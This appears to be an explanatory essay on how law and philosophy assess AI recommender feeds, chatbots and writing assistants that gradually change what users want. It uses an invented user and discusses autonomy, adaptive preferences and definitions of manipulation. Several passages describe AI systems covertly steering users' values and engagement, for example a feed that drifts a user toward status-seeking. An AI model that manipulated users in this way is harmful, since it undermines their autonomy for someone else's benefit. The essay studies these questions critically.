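# How law and philosophy treat AI systems that slowly change what people want

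## What it means for an AI system to change what someone wants

Preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants. Wants shift with age and experience, and under the influence of parents, teachers, friends, advertisers and now software. Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees on a social media feed or video site, using past activity to predict what the user will click or watch. Chatbots discuss decisions with users, and writing assistants suggest wording. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and law now debate whether such systems alter what their users care about over months or years, and whether anyone should be held responsible if they do.

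Most law protects single choices. A court can set aside a contract that someone signed under threat, and a regulator can fine a shop for advertising a false price. Neither has an obvious way to protect someone who made thousands of free and informed choices and ended up wanting different things.

Ana is an invented user who scrolls a feed and talks to a chatbot every day for two years. At the start, she spends her weekends with friends and helps run a neighbourhood festival. By the end, she sees those friends less and doesn't much mind. She trades shares from her phone and thinks a lot about where she stands compared with other people. Nobody lied to her, and she doesn't regret any single purchase. If someone offered her the old tastes back, she would refuse because she likes the new ones better.

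### Choices, beliefs, preferences and values

Four different things could have changed in Ana, and people often don't distinguish them in everyday talk. In *Does the Law Change Preferences?* (2021), the law professors Arlen and Kornhauser separate them using the example of a woman ordering dinner, and a restaurant setting can illustrate all four.

- A choice changes when the kitchen runs out of fish and the diner orders pasta. Tomorrow she will order fish again.
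- A belief changes when she learns how intelligent octopuses are. She already avoided eating highly sentient animals, so she stops ordering octopus, though what she wants from a meal is the same as before.
- A preference changes when, after a year of spicy lunches, she picks the hot dish over the mild one at the same price and with the same information.
- A value changes when she comes to think that food ought to be local. She now judges meals by a standard she did not use before, and may feel uneasy about her own liking for imported beef.

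A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, which shows in what people choose or in what they say when asked. A value is a lasting view of what is worth wanting, which people use to judge their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options alone leaves out why people rank them that way. For example, two people may both prefer to stay in on Saturday, one to save money and the other to look after a parent.

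Scholars disagree about what counts as a preference and when one has changed. In *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* (2021), Porat counts tastes, values and even addictions. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues define preferences more broadly, to include any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking. Under that definition, almost any popular app changes preferences. Arlen and Kornhauser define a preference much more narrowly, as a person's all-things-considered ranking of the options, which changes only if the person adopts new standards of evaluation or combines the old ones differently.

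Arlen and Kornhauser's strictness supports a sceptical argument that any claim about AI changing what people want has to answer. Other scholars had proposed three ways in which law shapes what people want, for instance by expressing how harmful some conduct is. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that all three change people's beliefs about the conduct and its consequences, not their preferences. Someone could describe Ana's case in the same way. Perhaps she always wanted security and respect, and the feed only persuaded her that trading brings both. The complaint would then be about information, and the law already has rules on misleading information.

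One way to tell a changed belief from a deeper change in what someone wants is to correct the belief and see whether the want remains. Suppose a friend shows Ana that her trading loses money. If she stops, she wanted to trade because she believed it made money. If she carries on because she likes being a person who trades, the change is deeper. Behaviour alone cannot show which change has occurred. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both how rational people are and what they prefer from watching them, unless the observer adds normative assumptions. The same clicks could come from someone who is skilfully getting what she wants or from someone who wants something else and is bad at getting it.

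People also have preferences about which preferences to have, called meta-preferences. A smoker who wishes cigarettes held no appeal has one. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people start themselves and generally welcome, with manipulation, which an outside party carries out without the target's permission. Whether manipulation must also be hidden or intended is disputed. Ana endorses her new tastes, so they fit her meta-preferences, but she might object to how she acquired them if she knew.

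### The loop between behaviour and preference

According to Franklin and colleagues, preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also often comes first and produces new preferences. A recommender system turns this into a loop because it responds to what people do and influences what they do next.

Ana might pause on a clip in which a stranger shows off a trading profit. The software logs the pause as a sign of interest and ranks similar clips higher. Ana sees more of them, watches some, opens an account and picks up the vocabulary. As she gets better at it, she may come to like it more, because people on average prefer activities that come easily to them. She then looks for the clips on purpose, which gives the software a stronger signal than her first idle pause did.

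Experiments support the step from acting to wanting. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research going back to early social psychology in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect appears most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. A feed could therefore plausibly turn Ana's mild curiosity about markets into a real taste. There is less reason to think it could directly wear down her attachment to old friends, though that attachment might fade anyway because she spends less time with them. Something similar happens in ordinary shopping. People often form tastes and discover wants while deciding, as The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* points out.

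Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from choices and "stated" when they ask people about it. Commercial recommenders rely heavily on revealed preferences. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have widely dropped systems that use ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. However, people's behaviour can differ sharply from their preferences. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a recovering alcoholic, who does not want anyone to offer him drinks, whatever his past behaviour might predict. The essay also points out that when a system predicts a user better after a year, it may have learned her tastes or nudged her towards tastes that are easier to predict. The click record looks much the same in both cases, which makes it hard for investigators to tell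 which happened.

### Feeds, chatbots and writing assistants

A feed changes what people want mainly through exposure. It determines which people, products and ways of life a user sees every day, which shapes what seems normal or admirable. Many companies tune their feeds for engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. These companies don't need to care whether a user takes up trading shares or growing tomatoes, as long as the user keeps coming back.

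A chatbot selects which considerations to present and how much to say about each, even though it has no ranked list. If Ana asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city, the reply can include four sentences about her career and one about her friends without recommending anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 200 US adults, who advised people facing real dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to advocate values or recommend an action. The rest read fixed AI-written considerations. Those who had chatted then gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference came mainly from a rise in self-enhancement, the group of values that covers personal advancement.

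The shift was in the same direction as Ana's, but it was not the same kind of change, because it had almost vanished by the next task. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities active during one judgement, which respond to context, from a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which generally changes over years. A ten-minute experiment can't show whether hundreds of such conversations add up to a lasting change.

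Writing assistants can influence users more intimately, because users present the system's words as their own. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate later reported attitudes that leaned towards that side. One possible explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, including what they write. If Ana lets an assistant draft her posts about trading, she may come to remember herself as keener on it than she was.

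### Changed compared with what?

Ana's preferences would have changed even without her phone. People's priorities shift as their roles change, and a woman in her mid-thirties may drift from old friends for many reasons. To say that an AI system changed what she wants is to compare her preferences with a baseline, meaning how they would have developed without it. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) makes this comparison when it defines "drift" as a gradual and often unnoticed move from a baseline towards a state that would not normally arise otherwise.

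Kanwal and Tran write the comparison as a formula:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's actual behavior, π₀ is the baseline, E is the expected value, and d is a measure of distance. Suppose a survey could score the weight Ana gives to status out of ten, and her score rose from 3 to 7 in two years. If a competitive new job would have raised it to 5 anyway, the final gap between the two paths is 2, even though her score rose by 4. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both the size of the gap at each moment and its sum over time. The second limit matters for slow change because a gap that stays small every week can still add up over years.

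The formula does not specify which baseline to use. The obvious choice is no system at all, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational program the fair comparison may be a human tutor. For Ana, the baseline could be no feed, a feed in date order, or the feed most of her friends use, and each would give a different answer. The baseline also does not describe how she ought to be. Kanwal and Tran accept that a person's existing path may already include addiction or the effects of discrimination, and that leaving it alone may then not be good for her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise warns that an assistant that holds users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which they would grow.

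### Why most law looks at choices

Legal tests for whether a decision was free and informed mostly start from whatever the person wanted at the time. In contract law, an open textbook from CAUL, the Australasian university librarians' council, lists duress, undue influence, unconscionability, mistake and misrepresentation as the grounds on which apparent consent fails. EU data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", as quoted by the website Deceptive Design. The European Commission gives the example of a film service that also asks for customers' political beliefs. A customer may think she has to answer to get the films, so her consent is not free.

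The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a consumer protection law, defines when a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour. The trader must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a "transactional decision" (roughly, a decision about a product or contract) that they would not otherwise have taken. This comparison is made one decision at a time. The directive expressly does not restrict ordinary marketing that influences people's perceptions and behaviour without impairing informed choice.

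Under the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1980 policy statement, an unfair practice must cause a substantial injury that its benefits do not outweigh and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Emotional and other subjective harms ordinarily do not qualify. The commissioners wrote that they act "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions" but to remove obstacles to free decision-making. Ana's trading losses might therefore count as an injury, but caring less about her friends almost certainly would not. Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* traces four decades in which US officials of both parties saw informed choice as the purpose of consumer protection, before a more recent turn towards sector-wide rules and cases against market leaders.

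Standard economic models reinforce the habit by treating preferences as stable and as coming from outside the model. Economists then rank legal rules by how well they satisfy those preferences. That ranking loses its basis if the rules themselves change the preferences, as Arlen and Kornhauser point out.

Porat also sets out two objections to letting the state change what people want: it infringes their freedom to form their own preferences, and officials will be tempted to serve their own interests. He thinks both objections are weaker in some cases, mainly because the benefits of intervening there outweigh the drawbacks. He adds that the state and the law cannot avoid influencing preferences anyway, and that markets also change them daily, citing examples such as Facebook and smartphones. Both objections are about the state shaping preferences, so they are weaker against a rule that stops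 a company from doing so. But they apply again once a regulator has to decide which of Ana's wants are bad.

The worry about restraint is that a free and informed choice may no longer be independent of the system that shaped it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from the flourishing that comes from commitments a person has thought through and can revise. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that one early permission can lead to a gradual loss of autonomy that nobody could foresee when giving it. Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, had already asked whether legal notions of consent and intent still fit once algorithms help to construct preferences. For example, Ana accepted a product's terms of service at 34 and would accept them again at 36, but the product may have helped to form her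 tastes in between. It is hard to see why her second acceptance should count as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Five questions

Disputes about cases like Ana's keep coming back to the same five questions.

1. What changed? It may have been her choices, her beliefs, her preferences or her values, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.
2. How do we know? Ana's own report and her click history both describe where she ended up. Neither describes where she would have been without the feed and the chatbot.
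3. Who caused it? Candidates include the feed, the chatbot, the people who made the clips, a rising stock market and Ana herself, who did the scrolling.
4. What makes it wrong, if anything does? She heard no lies and has no regrets, so the answer has to come from some account of manipulation, or of what makes a desire a person's own.
5. What would a remedy do? Money could cover trading losses, and a redesign could protect the next user. Giving Ana her old preferences back would mean changing what she wants a second time, and this time against her wishes.

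## Is a changed desire still one's own? Thought experiments on autonomy

Ana likes her new tastes and would not go back to the old ones. If something went wrong during those two years, the problem may be that her new tastes are not really her own. Philosophers discuss this as a question about autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own desires and values, and they disagree about what makes a desire or value one's own. They often argue from invented cases because they can then keep a person's desires the same and vary only how she came to have them.

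### The fox who went off grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox sees grapes on a high vine, fails to reach them and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to criticize the utilitarian habit of judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox would lose nothing if someone fenced off the vine, since he already thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never eat them. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person forms by adjusting to the options she has, usually without realizing it.

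People also adjust their desires on purpose. A runner with a bad knee, for example, may teach herself to love swimming. Elster called this character planning and saw no threat to autonomy in it, but he had trouble saying how it differs from the change in the fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) examines his attempts to explain the difference. Elster describes the fox's change as "purely causal", but the runner's change has causes too. He also says that the change happens behind the fox's back, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks that hunger undermines autonomy.

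Colburn himself argues that the fox is under covert influence, meaning an influence that would no longer explain the desire if the person knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it for the taste. A viewer who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but unless she now has a reason of her own, her desire is an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that he did so only because they were too high.

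Ana's indifference to her old friends might be a case of sour grapes. Suppose she spent her evenings on her phone, the invitations stopped, and she decided she had never enjoyed their dinners much. Her liking for trading is different, because the feed gave her a new option instead of taking one away.

Colburn's test applies to both. If Ana learned that the trading clips multiplied because she once paused on one, she might reply that everyone finds hobbies by accident, and carry on. She hadn't noticed the influence, but that alone doesn't make it covert. If instead she took up trading because everyone her age seemed to be doing it, and then learned that her feed had picked out the few who were, she would no longer have that reason to trade, so the influence would be covert.

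Even an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour, counts for something. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss such preferences altogether. A man who has come to accept a small flat is still content there, and a government that ignored his contentment would be treating him badly.

### Wanting what one wants to want

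In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known account of what makes a desire one's own. It relies on meta-preferences, which he called second-order desires. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, explains it through two of Frankfurt's drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict rejects her craving and experiences it as an outside force. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would choose to keep it. On Frankfurt's view, he has made the desire his own by endorsing it, even though he isn't free to stop.

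This account is attractive because a person's desire can be her own even if she didn't invent herself from nothing, and because she is the one who judges whether it is, however odd it looks to others. Ana easily meets the standard, since she wants to trade and wants to be someone who wants to trade.

But a person's endorsement of a desire has causes too. Colburn discusses a case from Marilyn Friedman about a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If meta-preferences override other preferences, she must suppress her dislike of washing up to be autonomous. Friedman found it more plausible that she would gain autonomy by trusting the dislike and questioning the wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that this wish could be a case of sour grapes, if her society offers little to independent-minded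 women.

Adding another level doesn't help, because if the woman also approves of her wish to be obedient, someone can ask where that approval came from, and ask the same at each higher level. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so the questions can stop. Talbert, who largely sides with Frankfurt, assumes his critics will still see a regress.

A feed can plausibly shape both a person's desires and the standards by which she judges them. Ana's clips showed people making money, and many of the clips also praised ambition and mocked anyone content to coast. They may have given her both the taste for trading and the standard by which she now approves of it. If so, her approval is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

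### Ann, Beth and the dean

Alfred Mele gave a clearer version of the problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth, her equally gifted colleague, has thought hard about her life over many years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, as Ann would.

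Ann and Beth now have the same values, so any account that looks only at a person's present state of mind has to treat them alike. Frankfurt accepted this about moral responsibility. In a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he wrote that if someone stands wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". A review of Mele's *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests Frankfurt could say that manipulated people are not themselves and so do not really identify with their new desires. That would preserve the intuition about Beth, but it would make the account depend on how she came to have her desires.

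Historical accounts explicitly hold that whether a desire is one's own depends on how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the relevant kind of freedom to a sunburn, which only the sun can cause. Two patches of skin can be equally red when only one of them is sunburnt. Similarly, Ann's devotion to work may be her own while Beth's is not, because they came to it differently.

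Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains what Mele thinks went wrong with Beth. On his account, her values bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of them. Mele's objection depends on both the bypassing and her inability to get rid of the values. He would worry less about a value that someone instilled by bypassing Beth's judgement if she could drop it when she thought best.

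Another of Mele's examples shows that a good history is not enough either. Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. Later she decides the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, but can't. She acquired the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. So even if Ana's interest in trading began innocently, it matters whether she could give it up if she judged that she should.

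Ana is harder to classify than Beth, who was brainwashed in a single night. Ana watched the clips, read about markets, opened an account and had two years to reconsider, so she was using her capacities for much of that time. But each step was too small to prompt much thought, and she never faced a choice between her old life and her new one. Beth's case therefore doesn't settle what to say about someone who changed a little every day.

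### Would she mind if she knew?

In the 1991 version of John Christman's test, as Weimer reports it, a desire is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved had she considered it, and if her approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. By 2007 Christman was asking whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how it came about.

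Suppose someone showed Ana the whole record, including her first idle pause, the re-ranking that followed, the company's interest in her viewing time and the festival meetings she skipped. She might be appalled, because she thought she had discovered trading for herself. Christman's test would then count against the desire, even though she was happy with it an hour earlier. Or she might not mind, and go back to her phone. Either way, Ana makes the judgment, which is an advantage over letting an expert decide which of her wants are genuine.

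Weimer objects that Beth's answer depends on her present state of mind. If she finds out about the dean, she will judge what he did by the values his brainwashers gave her. Because she now values philosophical output very highly, she may well be grateful. Ann would pass the same test, so it would again fail to distinguish them. A legal test based on a person's approval would excuse the most effective systems, because the more thoroughly a system changes someone, the more likely she is to approve of how it did so.

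Weimer therefore prefers to look at the history directly. A court could not rely on Ana's reaction alone, but it might still learn a lot from it. Her being appalled would be much stronger evidence than indifference, because she has every motive to defend the life she now leads.

### The problem of upbringing

Parents and schools give children values without their consent and before they can assess them, and the same child raised in another family would have different values. If a desire stops being one's own whenever its causes bypassed one's judgement, then very few of most adults' desires are their own. The same applies to the values they would use to criticise a recommendation feed.

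A theory that sorts histories into good and bad needs a non-arbitrary line between causes that defeat autonomy and the regular causes that affect everyone, which Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, see as a general difficulty. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* makes the related point that many ordinary influences may bypass people's capacities too. It also offers part of a reply, which is that philosophers who worry about bypassing need not hold that it always removes responsibility.

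Mele's own formula, which he offers for moral responsibility, is much narrower. It covers someone who for years had values that ruled out even wanting to act in a certain way, and who was responsible for having them. Manipulators then suddenly and radically change those values without his consent, and he acts on the new ones. An ordinary upbringing falls outside the formula because a small child has no settled values to overwrite.

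Mele also requires only that people lack a certain kind of history, not that they have a good one. He does this to allow for beings like Athena, an imaginary woman who springs into existence with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, her values could be her own even though she has no past.

Ana had settled adult values at 34, and in that respect she is more like Beth than like a child. But the change in her was gradual and partial, so she falls outside Mele's formula. The feed may still have undermined her responsibility, since Mele offers the formula as only one way to lose it.

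Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests another way to distinguish acceptable influence from suspect influence. Parents who teach honesty can explain why they do it, and a child can hear the explanation and go on valuing honesty. A convert brainwashed by a cult may say she saw the light, but that is not why she holds her beliefs. On this view, an upbringing is suspect if it would stop working once the child understood it. That seems right, and the same test can be applied to a feed by asking whether its effect on Ana would last if she were told plainly how it works.

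Talbert would rather drop the historical condition altogether. He discusses another of Mele's characters named Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because the act expresses real ill will. But his argument is about blame, and while a friend may fairly resent Ana's neglect however it came about, Ana may still have a complaint against the company about what it did to her.

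### The nobleman and the vampire

If the later Ana is a compromised judge, perhaps the earlier Ana should decide. Derek Parfit explores that idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) through the story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks her as a corrupted later self.

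Years later the husband, now middle-aged, asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from the promise. The younger self still has a complaint even though the husband changed only by growing older, not by being brainwashed.

The story loses some of its force if the politics are reversed. Suppose a young man despises the peasants, binds his wife in the same way, and grows kinder with age. Few people would want her to hold him to his youthful contempt. Values aren't better or more one's own because they came first, and readers probably sympathize with the nobleman in large part because they sympathize with his ideals. Ana at 34 would have objected to her own future, which is a reason to look closely at what happened to her but can't settle the matter.

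L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers the same difficulty from the viewpoint of someone who has not yet changed. In one example, you have a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Your friends have all done it, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful but that you cannot understand what it is like until you are one. Paul calls such an experience transformative in two ways. It teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise, and it changes what you care about.

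The usual advice on rational choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and pick the better one. In Paul's vampire case, you cannot estimate how good life as a vampire would be, because you have no idea what it is like. You also don't know whose standards to use, since you may find blood-drinking repulsive now but will love it once you are a vampire. The enthusiasm of friends who have already become vampires is little help, because they are judging by their new standards. Paul saw the same structure in real decisions, such as whether to have a child. She suggested that people might base such choices partly on whether they want to discover who they would become.

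Ana's refusal to have her old tastes back resembles the vampires' testimony. It shows that her new tastes are established, but it is weak evidence that the change was good for her. Unlike someone deciding whether to become a vampire, though, Ana could have had some idea beforehand of what trading shares would be like. The person in Paul's story also knows that a transformation is on offer and can turn it down, whereas Ana only ever chose whether to watch the next clip.

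Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), declines to put either self in charge. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, whose differing values a decision should combine into a weighted average. Suppose Ana at 36 is deciding how to spend next year. Her scores out of ten might look like this:

| | Festival and friends | Trading |
|---|---|---|
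| Ana at 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Ana at 36 | 4 | 7 |
| Average, equal weights | 6 | 5 |
| Average, present self weighted three to one | 5 | 6 |

If her selves get equal weight, she should go back to the festival, but if her present self gets three times as much, she should keep trading. A fuller version would include her future selves, whose values depend partly on which option she takes. Pettigrew largely lets people set their own weights, though he argues that past selves have some claim when the present self benefits from their sacrifices. The averaging also assumes that a 7 from one self means as much as a 7 from another, which is hard to check.

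Averaging across selves is a sensible way for an individual to think about a career or parenthood. It works less well when an outside party can influence which selves come to exist. A feed that turns Ana into a keen trader for thirty years adds thirty years of selves who approve of trading. One could give less weight to selves that a company produced for its own benefit, but identifying them requires asking how their desires arose, a question the averaging seemed to avoid. Designers of recommender systems face a mathematical version of this choice when they decide whether to judge the result by the user's earlier or later preferences.

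### Authenticity on a feed

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, applies some of these ideas to social media. He concentrates on two dimensions of authenticity, or being true to oneself. The first, volitional alignment, is Frankfurt's idea that people should act on desires they endorse. The second, self-understanding, means knowing what those desires are, or learning enough about oneself to form good ones. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but longs to paint lacks volitional alignment. She may also have lacked self-understanding until a colleague asked whether she saw herself practising law for ever.

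Brown thinks current feeds are bad for alignment because they learn mainly from behaviour. He reproduces a simplified scoring rule in which the predicted chance of a share counts ten times as much as the chance of a like, and the chance of a comment three times as much. The rule also adds points for expected viewing time and subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news, but no term represents what users want to want. Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them into the final weeks, without being paid to.

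This criticism applies to a user who regrets her evenings online, but not to Ana, whose desires and meta-preferences agree by the end. A feed can make the two agree either by giving people what they endorse or by changing what they endorse to match what they click on, and volitional alignment alone does not distinguish these.

Brown argues that a change in desire prompted by software can be a gain in authenticity when it comes from better self-understanding. Brown's example is Hao, an invented bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He starts to think about a side of himself that had faded into the background, and wants to explore it. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian and bisexual stories and a "sapphic" playlist.

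The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who let algorithms tell them about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that Hao and House did not defer to anything, because they themselves answered the question that the recommendations raised.

Brown is more worried about Farah, an invented progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. But the system may have picked the content because of her neighbourhood, and she is trying to overcome a trait she doesn't have. Ana could have made a similar mistake if she took the flood of trading clips as a sign that she had a feel for markets. Brown wants recommenders to explain which similarities lie behind a suggestion, so that users can check such conclusions. He also wants users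 to have more control, though he admits that someone who sees only what she asks for may never come across a surprise like House's.

Bonicalzi and colleagues reach a similarly mixed view with a different argument. They distinguish the capacities that make someone autonomous from the right to be treated as autonomous. A clickbait headline that fools nobody leaves people's capacities intact, but it may still violate the right, because its designer treated readers as targets to exploit. In the same way, a company might have wronged Ana by how it tried to influence her, even if nobody can show that her new desires are not her own.

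Bonicalzi and colleagues use two measures for the capacities themselves: endorsement, much as Frankfurt understands it, and responsiveness to reasons, the ability to notice relevant considerations and act on them. The second can be tested in Ana's case without reconstructing her past. Suppose she learns that an old friend is ill. If the news affects what she does, her self-government is reasonably intact by this measure. If she can no longer take in such considerations, something is wrong even if she is perfectly content.

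Feeds can damage both capacities. A recommender system sorts users into categories and shows them more of what fits, so a category that meant little to someone becomes central to how she sees herself. Bonicalzi and colleagues mention a user who comes to think of herself as a fan of some music genre. Ana's idea of herself as a trader could have grown the same way. Seeing mostly similar content can also leave people out of practice at dealing with opposing views.

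But the same systems can also help people govern themselves. People have limited time and attention, and a good filter can narrow their options to a few they can weigh properly. It can also direct them to reliable sources, or to interests they would not have found alone. Because people are often wrong about their own motives, a record of their behaviour may sometimes describe their tastes more accurately than they would. Ana's feed would have helped her govern herself if, after six months, it had shown her how her evenings had changed and asked whether she was happy with that.

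Bonicalzi and colleagues don't object to outside influence in itself, since everyone's character is shaped by their surroundings. They are seriously concerned when a system repeatedly exploits people's cognitive weaknesses to steer them towards options that serve someone else's interests more than the preferences they consider central to who they are. Ana's feed served the company's interest in keeping her watching. It may also have exploited a weakness, but whether that would count as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation has to be intentional.

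## Can a feed manipulate its users if nobody means it to?

Suppose the company that runs Ana's feed gave its engineers one goal, to increase viewing time. The software learned that showing people more trading clips after they watched one kept them watching, and over two years a few million users came to care more about money and status. No engineer planned this change, and nobody noticed it because the company tracked minutes watched and had no measure of what users cared about.

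Many people would say the feed manipulated Ana. Others would reply that manipulation needs a manipulator, and that this story has none. The disagreement also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act targets manipulative techniques that someone uses "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes that a systematic pattern in a system's behaviour can count as intent, without any human-like plan.

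Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), sorts most definitions into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Ana's feed has a little of each. Autoplay starts the next clip before she has decided to watch it, a run of winning traders gives her a false picture of the odds, and seeing so many successful strangers makes her feel left behind.

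### Does the influence have to be hidden?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decision-making, which typically works by exploiting a weakness. People can get by on reliable assumptions about what influences them, without knowing every cause of their choices. For example, a smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess roughly who put it there and why. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden.

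Ana knows that software picks her clips. She probably assumes it picks things she likes and that other people's feeds look much the same. If both assumptions are wrong, the influence on her was plausibly hidden, and it may have exploited her habit of comparing herself with others.

But Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. They reason that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their behaviour, but don't expect others to meddle with it deliberately, as happens in *The Truman Show*. The company behind Ana's feed may well keep its ranking formula secret, but perhaps only to stop video makers from gaming it. If so, the feed did not manipulate her under this definition.

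Susser and colleagues also describe "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They introduce the category because it is hard to prove that an attempt at manipulation succeeded. It doesn't obviously remove the need for intent, so it may not cover a company that is merely careless. If manipulation requires intentionally hiding an influence, nobody should expect it from a feed whose makers aren't trying to hide theirs.

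If manipulation must be hidden, some deliberate designs also don't count as manipulation. Uber used to line up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which exploits people's need for time to decide. Susser and colleagues judge that this was not obviously manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening. By the same reasoning, autoplay might not count even if an engineer built it to keep Ana watching. The requirement that manipulation be hidden is still influential in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user.

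### Influence that ignores a person's reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk thinks that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows a case in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. The father acts openly, yet what he does looks manipulative. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it. Victims would then seem partly to blame for not noticing, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

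He defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they poll well would still count as manipulative.

This early version still relied on the manipulator's intention. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces intention with function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whether or not any one person intended that. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people engaged, and it selects videos regardless of whether they give anyone a good reason to watch.

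Ana's feed is therefore manipulative on this view, whatever the engineers intended. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with one chosen to reveal reasons. A feed chosen to show Ana her reasons for and against trading would have included a realistic proportion of people who lost money, whereas hers showed whichever clips held her attention.

The drawback is that much of ordinary life also counts as manipulative, including a lot of selling and the way parents handle small children. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation isn't always wrong. But then knowing that Ana's feed is manipulative isn't enough to establish whether she has a complaint.

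### Too little room for reflection

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the theory of nudges, defines manipulation as a matter of degree. As Susser and colleagues quote him, an influence is manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition mentions neither secrecy nor intent, so a feed can be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be.

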